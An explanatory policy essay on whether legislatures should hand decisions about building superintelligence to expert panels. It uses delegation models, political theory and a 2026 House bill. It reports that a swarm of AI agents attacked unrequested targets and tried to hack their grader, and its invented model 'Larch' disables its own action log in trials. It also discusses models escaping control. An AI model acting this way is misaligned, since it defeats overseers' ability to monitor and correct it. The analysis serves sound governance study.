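# Delegating the decision to build superintelligence to expert safety bodies: how it would work and where it fails

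## Who decides now, and what delegating the decision would mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has announced such a system, but several companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, are working toward one. The most capable general-purpose AI models of the day go by the name of frontier models, and several bills in the US Congress define them by the computing power that went into training them. A number of proposals would have elected governments hand decisions about this work to a body of experts, much as governments handed the licensing of reactors to nuclear commissions. Such a grant is a delegation: one body, the principal, gives another, the agent, the power to decide something, on terms that the principal sets and can change. ("Agent" in this sense has nothing to do with AI agents.)

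The proposals are urgent because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. In mid-2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, but added, as Scientific American reported, "We are not there yet." By September the figure was over 90 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code is only one part of research, so these figures don't measure Claude's share of the work of building its successor. Still, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this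 process was starting across the industry.

### Who decides in December 2026

The heads of a few companies currently decide how far and how fast to develop AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe enough, before the training runs it expects to raise a model's capabilities most. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed this in a September statement, which Kanchwala summarizes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. These rules may be good, but each company wrote its own and can change them.

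The White House puts pressure on these choices and informally approves some releases, though no statute settles who decides. President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). According to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), Trump then threatened to use criminal and regulatory power against the companies if they tried to slow development. In late September he brought their leaders to Washington to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary but "morally binding" agreement that allows them to meet to set safety standards. The next morning the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended the signing, revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. In Austin's reading, the administration can approve the coordination it likes and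 keep antitrust law available against any it dislikes, including an agreement to slow down.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. They say they modeled it on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that FINRA works because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the new authority has no overseer. A few state laws also apply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't need anyone's permission to build.

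### What company leaders say about who should decide

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The second step was "democratic coordination", and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei used "democratic coordination" to mean that frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stood in the way. The speed of progress had alarmed him, as had an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

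By November, Amodei was describing the same step differently. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents it as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace. It outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing, meaning a deliberate limit on how fast capabilities grow. The law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses that passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

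Altman agreed with the September essay within hours. "We need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and he promised evaluators with the same access. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei first wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. Altman welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for legislation or a waiver, according to Kanchwala. He warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI and that one company or country could gain too much power through it. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*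 (Faisal, 2026) explains that the frontier companies would agree on those limits, loosen them as confidence in safety grew, and prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

The same month, AI leaders also argued about delegating decisions to AI itself. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, and that executives at other companies objected. According to The Straits Times, Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman against a loss of "agency and control". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted any such surrender and said that AI must answer to "legitimate democratic processes".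 He added that government by AI would be a "terrible idea" and that the case against autocracy applies to it equally. He distinguished it from AI that drives cars, designs medicines or writes software, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. That distinction is sound for cars but harder to apply to AI research, because a model that plans its successor's training also helps determine what the successor will be.

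Nobody in this group defends rule by machines, and nearly all of them speak well of democracy. They are less clear about when a public authority could tell them no. In a September television interview, Amodei said he might accept oversight by "the right combination of governments", but that this would take years. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, contrasts that timetable with Amodei's forecast that very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Lovely's main objection is that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build the technology, and the companies have already made that decision for everyone else.

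### The chain of delegation

An arrangement that answered this objection would start with the public. Voters elect a legislature, which passes a statute that creates an agency, names the decisions it may make and gives it a standard to apply. The agency appoints a panel of experts to make the technical judgment. The panel cannot run every test itself, so it relies on private assessors who work inside the developer, whose staff know more about the model than anyone else in this chain.

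Authority passes down this chain and evidence passes back up, and either transfer can fail at any link. A legislature that writes a vague test leaves the agency to invent one, and an assessor who sees only what the developer chooses to show will send the panel a flattering report. The arrangement counts as delegation only if each principal can also find out what its agent did and take the power back.

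Who gives an assessor its authority matters more than its job title. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He cites a critic of METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei gave as his example, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An assessor in that position is the developer's agent, not the public's, however honest its reports. If a statute put the same people there, they would hold a different office.

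*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to halt work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, each moving the decision further from the individual developer. A developer might pause voluntarily, under public pressure. A group of developers might agree in advance to pause under set conditions. They might instead hire a single auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. Or the law might require both the tests and the pause. The trigger is nearly the same in all four, but only the legal version gives anyone outside the industry the power to force a pause. The proposal also notes that competitors who agree to stop work together may be breaking antitrust law, an obstacle the companies complain of today.

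### Four questions inside one decision

The decision to build superintelligence involves at least four choices: whether to build it at all, how much risk is acceptable, whether a given system meets that standard, and when to proceed.

Whether to build superintelligence is a question about what kind of future people want, and a perfect safety record would not settle it. Altman and Brockman concede as much when they write that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted by Faisal). Lovely asks whether any public would vote for a technology meant to replace its labor. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great and that safe construction is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe construction was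 not possible. That is a real condition, but Anthropic judges whether it has been met. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risk small.

Altman said in an interview that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. Austin quotes him and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. This objection would hold even if Altman had picked the right level of acceptable risk.

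Judging whether a system meets the standard is the part of the decision most like ordinary expert work. A system passes if *p*, the probability that it causes some defined catastrophe, is no higher than *p\**, the highest probability the public will tolerate. Engineers can study *p*, though they may estimate it badly, but they can't determine *p\** through engineering.

The decision about when to proceed is partly technical and partly political. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. An expert panel could examine that forecast. But the delay would also hold back medicines and might let a rival country catch up, and computer scientists have no special standing to weigh those losses. Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's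 *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), but that standard still leaves the decision to him.

### Advice, veto and licensing

An expert body may hold any of three powers. If it can only advise, it states its view and others decide. If it has a veto, a developer may go ahead unless the body objects. Under licensing, the developer may not go ahead until a public authority approves.

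Suppose that a company has trained a model named Larch and wants it to run most of the research on its successor. An assessor working in the company's offices puts Larch through 2,000 long trials, finds that it switched off the log of its own actions in six of them, and reports this to the panel. After some argument, the panel estimates a 1 in 200 chance that Larch escapes human control during the planned work. The agency rejects Larch because this exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the legislature set in the statute. Had the statute said only that the risk must be "reasonable", the agency or the panel would have had to choose the limit without a vote by the legislature.

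What happens to Larch next depends on how much power the body has and whether the panel finishes within its time limit, which is 30 days in this example.

| Power | The panel finds Larch too risky | The panel reaches no finding in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The company may proceed, at some cost in reputation | The company may proceed |
| Veto | Larch stays off | The company may proceed |
| Licensing | Larch stays off | Larch stays off |

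Veto and licensing give different results only when the panel reaches no clear finding, perhaps because the company sent its logs late or the panel had too few staff to read them. Under a veto, Larch starts work on day 31 anyway, so the company can gain by sending its logs late. Under licensing, the company loses money every day until the panel is satisfied, so it has a strong reason to send them. But a timid or understaffed panel can then hold back a safe model indefinitely without ever having to explain a refusal. A legislature choosing between the two must decide whether it would rather risk letting an unsafe model start or holding back a safe one when the panel knows too little.

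A company that loses can press the head of the agency, then ask legislators to relax the limit. Voters come last, at an election that may be two years away. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei likened political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Even with the 60 to 90 days he would write into law, Larch could have helped build several successors before anyone voted.

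The limit applies to each model separately, so the total risk grows as the panel licenses Larch's successors. If the panel licenses 20 models, each exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes control is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent. The legislature set no limit on this total. If each model is also somewhat more capable than the one before, the twentieth may be a superintelligence. The panel would then have ruled 20 times on whether a system met the standard, but no one in the chain would have decided whether to build superintelligence.

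## When a democracy can hand a decision to experts

A legislature that makes its own decisions about AI will do so without knowing much about AI systems. Experts it delegates to will know more but may want a different outcome. Political scientists have a small mathematical model of this trade-off. *Delegation*, a textbook chapter on the subject, uses the term "bureaucratic drift" for the gap between the policy a legislature wanted and the one its agency delivers.

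### What expertise is worth

Suppose the result of a policy is a number, *x*, and the legislature wants *x* to be 0. In AI policy, a positive *x* could mean that developers take more risk than the legislature wanted, and a negative *x* that they hold back useful work for no good reason. The result is *x* = *a* + *ε*, where *a* is the policy and *ε* is a shock that nobody controls, with mean zero and variance σ². The legislature's loss is *x*², so missing by 10 is four times as bad as missing by 5.

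A legislature acting alone cannot predict the shock, so its best choice is to set *a* at 0, which gives it an expected loss of σ².

An expert body can predict some of the shock. Call the share of the variance that it can predict ρ, a number between 0 and 1. The body also has a bias, *b*, meaning that it would like the result to be *b* instead of 0, perhaps because its members have worked in the industry. It picks a policy that offsets the part of the shock it can predict and steers the result toward *b*. The unpredictable part remains, so the legislature's expected loss is

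*b*² + (1 − ρ)σ².

The two terms add because the loss is quadratic. Huber and McCarty use the same property in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance* to add a further loss from the errors an agency makes in carrying out its own decisions. Leaving those errors aside, delegation is worthwhile only if *b*² is less than ρσ².

Suppose σ² = 100 and *b* = 4. If ρ is 0.8, the experts' knowledge reduces the loss by 80 and their bias adds 16. The loss falls from 100 to 36, so the legislature should delegate. If ρ is 0.1, the bias still adds 16 but the knowledge reduces the loss by only 10. The loss rises to 106, so the legislature should keep the decision even though it knows less than the experts. The break-even point is ρ = 0.16.

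In the model, uncertainty about superintelligence favors delegation only to the extent that experts can reduce it. If σ² rises to 1,000 but ρ falls to 0.01, the experts' knowledge is still worth only 10. AI experts disagree widely about the dangers, which suggests that ρ is low for at least some of the questions they would face. It is probably high when the question is whether Larch, the invented AI model from the previous section, switched off its own log, but it must be much lower when the question is whether a system ten generations later would stay under human control.

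The model also assumes that the legislature knows its target, which is set at 0. Experts' knowledge of the shock, measured by ρ, can help the legislature reach that target but has no bearing on what the target should be. Deciding whether to build superintelligence at all is largely a choice of target.

The legislature usually won't know *b* either. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 8, its average is still 4, but the average of its square is 32, and delegation now needs a ρ above 0.32. Appointing a like-minded chair may not help much. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) models an agency whose staff set a policy that is burdensome for the chair to change. Suppose the chair overrules the staff only when their policy is more than 4 away from what the chair wants. If the chair has no bias and the staff have a bias of 4, the chair lets their policy stand, and it misses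 what the legislature wants by the full 4. If the staff have a bias of 10, the legislature does best to appoint a chair with a bias of 4 in the opposite direction. The staff then set the policy at 0, because the chair would overrule anything closer to what they want.

Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, show that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion. *Random Cap* (2026), a paper on a related model, treats squared losses as mainly a convenience and constant bias as the more serious restriction. That restriction matters for AI because a panel might agree with the legislature about ordinary chatbots but diverge from it as models approach superintelligence, where the industry has the most to gain.

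A legislature may not know how likely each possible situation is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal with this problem who judges each rule by its worst case. The right action lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the agent knows where but always wants to go further by *b*. If the principal must fix the agent's options in advance, full discretion is best when *b* is at most 1/2 and no discretion is best when *b* is larger, so partial discretion offers no advantage.

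A principal can do better by randomizing the agent's options. The best rule then has a low default that is always available, a forbidden band just above it and, in some draws, a higher range where the agent may choose freely. At *b* = 1/2, the default is about 0.41, the forbidden band runs to at least 0.59, and the worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. The band prevents the agent from going slightly above the default, so the agent moves only when the case for a big step is strong. A legislature is unlikely to set an agency's powers by lot, but a low default with a hurdle above it is much like licensing. The result gives little reassurance where experts know little, because He and colleagues assume that the agent observes the true state, which is equivalent to ρ = 1.

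### Why experts should decide and not just advise

Legislators could also keep the vote and ask experts for advice, rather than delegate or decide in ignorance. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice, provided that the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A biased expert has a reason to shade the advice, and the listener knows this and discounts it, so information gets lost. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme.

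Both findings count against an AI panel that only advises, but they may not apply here. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) shows that a principal who is unsure of the expert's bias can do better by keeping control and asking for advice. *Accept or Reject* reports that delegation loses its advantage at small biases when the choice is yes or no instead of a point on a scale. Licensing is a yes-or-no choice, and an AI panel's biases would be hard to know in advance, so expertise alone is a weak reason to let the panel decide.

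Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that expert bodies could publish their advice and leave politicians to decide. Politicians cannot easily keep a promise when breaking it becomes attractive, however, and Tucker thinks this is the best reason to delegate.

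Central banks are the standard case. A government wants people to expect low inflation, because they set wages and prices according to the inflation they expect. Once wages and prices are set, the government can create a brief boom before an election by cutting interest rates. People see this coming and don't believe a promise of low inflation, so the country gets the inflation without the boom. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* describes the general problem, known as time consistency, in which a future chance to go back on a policy makes the policy less effective today. A central bank can make the promise believable if its governors face no election and their reputations depend on hitting a published target. It could do this even if it knew no more economics than the finance ministry (ρ = 0).

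AI policy has this kind of problem. By the time Larch turns out to exceed the legislature's risk limit, its developer has spent billions, an election is close and a rival country may be only months behind. These pressures were foreseeable when the legislature set the limit. The limit will not deter a company from training the model if the company expects the government to give way.

An independent body could keep to a cautious policy, but only if politicians let it. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet show that narrow mandates are credible when policymakers' bias comes from time inconsistency, but not when their preferences differ from society's. A president who wants to be cautious next year but fears giving in when the time comes has a reason to delegate the decision. One who rejects slowing down, as Trump does, has no such reason and would have a strong motive to remove a mandate that someone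 else had created.

A commitment argument for delegation can also stop applying when the problem changes. In slides for a talk on his book *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) quotes the economist Larry Summers, who doubted that central banks still needed their independence once the main problem had become too little inflation. Tucker replies that elected politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because savers disliked it. Whichever of them is right about monetary policy, the independence of a panel created to hold back dangerous models would need the same kind of review if the danger proved smaller than its founders thought.

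Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, favor unelected decision-makers over elected ones for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort. They find that politicians do better where the public's later preferences are uncertain, where flexibility is valuable and where someone must compensate the losers. Politicians do worse where policy suffers from time inconsistency or where small, powerful interests have a large stake. Superintelligence has all of these features, so it matters a great deal which part of the decision is delegated.

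### Tucker's tests

Nearly every part of government has trouble keeping promises, so if that were reason enough to delegate, almost everything would go to independent agencies. Tucker therefore adds tests. The book lists seven, which Money and Banking reprints, and four matter most here: legislators can specify the goal and monitor progress toward it, the public's preferences are settled, the policy instruments are expected to work, and the agency won't have to make big choices about distribution, values or political power. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of the book, defines settled preferences as strong and consistent support across parties and over time. Tucker thinks financial stability passes this test, because nobody campaigns against it, and environmental policy does not.

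The previous section divided the decision about superintelligence into four questions, and they fare very differently.

| Question | Goal specified and monitored? | Preferences settled? | Instruments expected to work? | Free of big choices about distribution or power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build superintelligence | No | No | No | No |
| How much risk to accept | No, since the answer is itself the goal | No | Does not arise | No |
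| Whether a system meets the standard | Yes to the first, partly to the second | Mostly, once the limit is law | Unproven | Mostly |
| When to proceed | Only for fixed waits and conditions | No | Partly | No |

The decision whether to build superintelligence fails every test. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that over 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled development, and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium early in 2026, while several companies are racing ahead. Few technologies, if any, seem more likely to shift political power. A statute could tell a panel to approve superintelligence if it served the public interest, but that goal would be as vague as one of Tucker's examples, the instruction to America's broadcasting regulator to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity".

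Legislators have to set how much risk to accept before an agency can pursue that goal. Similarly, Tucker argues that politicians should choose, or at least approve, how resilient the financial system must be, and that the regulator should then work to that standard. According to Money and Banking, Congress never did this for the Federal Reserve. It gave the Fed a broader duty to protect financial stability without a numerical target, such as a limit on how often a crisis should be expected.

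Legislators have a reason to avoid setting an acceptable level of risk for AI, since anyone who votes to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster will have to defend that vote if the disaster comes. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, describe the old complaint that Congress delegates in order to shift blame. They reply that it usually delegates where its own procedures work badly, as with closing military bases, and seldom without constraints. Superintelligence differs from base closures because legislators haven't agreed on the goal. With bases, they all wanted a leaner military but couldn't trust themselves to choose which ones to close, because no one wanted to lose a local base.

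The decision best suited to delegation is whether a given system meets the standard. Once the statute contains the limit, the panel doesn't have to choose it, and legislators would have good reason to distrust themselves when a popular model fails. But the panel would be hard to monitor, because nobody can look up the true probability that Larch would have escaped the way they can look up last month's inflation. Tucker complains that banking supervision is a "trust us" regime for a similar reason. Supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a bank, so legislators can't hold them to account until after the bank fails. An AI panel reading confidential test results would be in the same position. Tucker also asks for a community of experts outside the agency who can check its work, but in AI, many of the people best placed to do so are employed by the companies under review.

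In deciding when to proceed, a panel could easily administer a fixed wait, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, or check whether a developer had met a list of conditions. Open-ended power over the pace of development would be harder to delegate, because the panel would have to weigh the losses from delay against the gain in safety.

A question that fails these tests may still be suitable for an agency under political control. Tucker wrote the tests for agencies insulated from both the president and the legislature, and regards political control as "sensible" where a policy cannot pass them. An ordinary department answering to the president could therefore run more of AI policy than an independent panel could. But the president could also pressure the department when Larch came up for approval, which independence was supposed to prevent.

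### The case against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl raised a deeper worry about guardianship in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy Versus Guardianship* (1985). Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* describes guardianship as resting on the belief that only a small minority of citizens is sufficiently qualified to rule. Dahl finds the idea in Plato, in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine of the vanguard party. Guardians would need technical knowledge, moral understanding and the will to pursue the public good. Nuclear strategy looks like the strongest possible case for guardianship.

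In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from the book, Dahl (1985) argues that they fail even there. The strategists' work raises moral questions: whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether a country may risk one to deter an enemy, when it may use the weapons and against which targets, and when it should surrender. Dahl's discussion of deterrence carries over most directly to AI. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, their value, and one's attitude to risk, such as whether one cares more about reaching the best result or avoiding the worst. The strategists may know more about the probabilities, but Dahl sees no reason to think them better judges of the rest, and suspects that their specialty may even dull their moral sense. He adds that where almost nothing can be specified, expert judgment itself relies on impressions and intuitions,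 including moral ones. In the model's terms, a panel with a low ρ has little to go on except its own values.

In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko rejects Dahl's case, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That may well be true, but someone would still have to identify those people, and Dahl holds that only the public can.

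In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, the philosopher David Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that the experts are right, but denies that this gives them authority. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The fallacy is to infer "I should rule" from "I know what the law should be". If that inference were valid, the truth of Catholicism would give Catholics a right to rule everyone else. Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones, could accept the claim to expertise.

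Caplan replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" seemed a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that the test of general acceptability came close to assuming the democracy it was meant to defend. Estlund had said in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that he thought some bosses could be legitimate. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique, argues that the test doesn't rule out every form of expert rule. It also makes a more modest argument, that different procedures may make different options available, so the public could choose the second-best of its options and still do better than experts choosing the best from a worse set. A pause in AI development could be an example if people would obey a pause they had voted for but resist the same one imposed by a panel.

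An AI panel would still have trouble passing Estlund's test. A reasonable person could accept that the panel's members know the field but distrust the panel because most of them have spent their careers trying to build superintelligence, or because most of them expect it to kill everyone.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Cristina Lafont objects to asking citizens for blind deference, by which she means obeying the decisions of people they have no control over. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* makes the related point that an expert's authority is supposed to make up for people's own unreliable judgment, so it fails if they face much the same problems in deciding whether to follow the expert. Someone who can't judge whether Larch is dangerous may not be able to judge which safety panel to believe either.

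### Drugs, reactors and the consent of voters

These arguments seem too broad. Voters let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keep medicines off the market and let nuclear regulators refuse to license reactors, and few feel that guardians have taken over. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the FDA's regime for AI-enabled medical devices as strong on accountability and adequate on legitimacy. The agency had authorized more than 1,250 of these devices as of early 2025. Manufacturers must submit evidence that any qualified person could review, advisory committees meet in public, and the agency can order recalls or withdraw a device it has approved. These are one analyst's ratings, but they fit the general picture of a regulator that people can watch and correct.

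The reply to Estlund works fairly well where experts judge whether something is safe. People of almost every outlook want safe and effective medicines, and they can check the FDA's judgment against decades of drug approvals. The reply works less well for superintelligence, partly because there is no track record to check. A license for a superintelligent system would also expose everyone to the risk, including people who would have refused, whereas patients and their doctors still decide whether to use a drug after the FDA approves it. Nuclear reactors fall in between, since neighbors bear a risk they didn't choose, but that risk is roughly limited to the surrounding area.

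So the comparison supports letting experts block superintelligence much more strongly than letting them approve it. Blocking it also harms people if the system would have cured their diseases, but it doesn't impose a new kind of danger on people who never agreed to it.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

A second reply is that an agency isn't a guardian, because the legislature that created it can take its power back. Rost argues that delegation to unelected bodies works because the principal can monitor the agent, assess its performance and revoke the grant. If a central bank lets inflation run too high for three years, legislators can change its mandate or wait for new governors, and prices will settle. The country is harmed, but it survives and learns from the mistake. Tucker lists "policy via trial and error" among the values of democracy, and revocable delegation fits that description.

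Trial and error works poorly when an error would kill everyone or be irreversible. It also takes surprisingly long to reveal a bad panel. The panel that licensed 20 models at the limit of 1 in 1,000 had a 98 percent chance of avoiding disaster. A panel ten times as lax, licensing 20 models with a risk of 1 in 100 each, would still have a chance of 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. Voters would therefore learn very little from 20 safe launches about which kind of panel they had.

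Legislators would learn more from near misses if developers had to report them. But legislators rarely look for problems themselves. Epstein and O'Halloran distinguish "police patrols", in which legislators inspect the agency's work, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for affected groups to complain. Fire alarms take less effort and are usually good enough, but for the most important AI failure, the complaint could come too late.

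An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Suppose a safe superintelligence is worth 10 if built now and 9 if built after a year's wait. There is a 5 percent chance that the system is unsafe, and a year of research would reveal whether it is. An unsafe system does 10 in damage if people can switch it off and 100 if they can't.

| | Build now | Wait a year, then build only if safe |
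|---|---|---|
| People can switch off an unsafe system | 9.0 | 8.55 |
| They cannot | 4.5 | 8.55 |

Building now is slightly better than waiting if there is an off switch, and much worse if there isn't. Even without the switch, building now has a positive expected value, so a panel that asked only whether the benefits exceeded the risks would approve it. But if nobody learned anything from the year of research, waiting would be worth 3.55 and building now would again be the better choice.

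Delay can also do irreversible harm. People die while they wait for medicines, and a rival government that built superintelligence first might never give up the advantage. These losses should be counted, and they may sometimes outweigh the danger of building it. But a panel that refuses a license can usually grant it a few months later. If it approves a system that no one can control, neither the panel nor the legislature can undo the decision, and dismissing the panel's members would not help.

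None of this shows that politicians are wiser than experts. A legislature could approve the same system and be just as wrong, and with a lower ρ. Dahl himself wrote in 1953 that it was "scarcely debatable" that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Even a well-run national vote would leave out everyone abroad, as *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* points out about nuclear weapons. One defense of delegation is that the public can consent to the experts' choices afterward by keeping or removing them. Irreversibility weakens this defense because the public may never get that chance, so it has to consent before the decision is made.

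Tucker's design rules include a modest version of this idea. An agency should consult key elected representatives before using its legal powers in a way that legislators and the public never remotely contemplated. For AI, a statute could go further and require a legislative vote before anyone switched on a system that people might be unable to switch off, while leaving the panel free to refuse on its own authority. The statute would also have to specify how to recognize such a system, because a series of licensed models could lead to one gradually.

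## How bills and laws of 2026 hand the decision to a regulator

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block the dangerous ones. The bills differ on who does the testing, who decides what is safe enough, and whether a model has to wait for government approval.

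The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the oldest of the three. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It turned one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it, but the July text shows in the most detail how such a law might work.

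### Three tiers of developer

The bill applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It must publish a report on each new model by the time the model is released. It must also report any "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. These reports go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

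A large frontier developer is one that, over the past 36 months, has taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did, and register with the Under Secretary. About every three months, it must report on catastrophic risks from the models it uses internally.

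For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These companies must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough.

Both upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a company that had raised $20 billion, spent it all on building a superintelligence and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would need no safety framework, auditor or IVO, and would not have to publish a report until it released the model. The Secretary of Commerce could still halt its work in an emergency but would have few ways to detect one.

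The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, and must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting them. Such advances let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing power. That is a reason to lower the computing threshold, which only Congress could do.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. The first is helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that isn't publicly available. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack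 or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition sets a minimum level of harm, which determines which disasters count toward *p*, the probability of a catastrophe as defined in the first section. It doesn't set *p\**, the highest probability the public will tolerate. It also puts serious injuries to 51 people in the same class as the death of everyone.

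The definition requires the harm to come from a single incident, so it leaves out some of what people fear most about superintelligence. There might never be an incident if companies and governments gradually handed their decisions to AI until nobody could take them back, or if one company used a superintelligence to gain lasting power by lawful means. The bill also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

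The government can stop a model only if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm would come later, so a model with a material chance of killing 51 people next year would qualify today. A court that gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning might instead require that a disaster be expected within days. The literal reading suits AI research better, because a company may not notice that its model is about to escape. But it would also let the Secretary halt almost any model that carried a catastrophic risk, and companies would surely challenge it.

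### One model's path through the bill

Larch, the invented model from the first section, belongs to a very large developer that wants to use it to run most of the research on its successor. The company isn't releasing Larch, so it doesn't have to publish a report on it. But the July bill also covers internal use, so the company's framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, and the IVO must assess the risks of that use. The IVO has a right to unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It reports at least every six months, and within seven days if it finds that an earlier favorable report is no longer valid.

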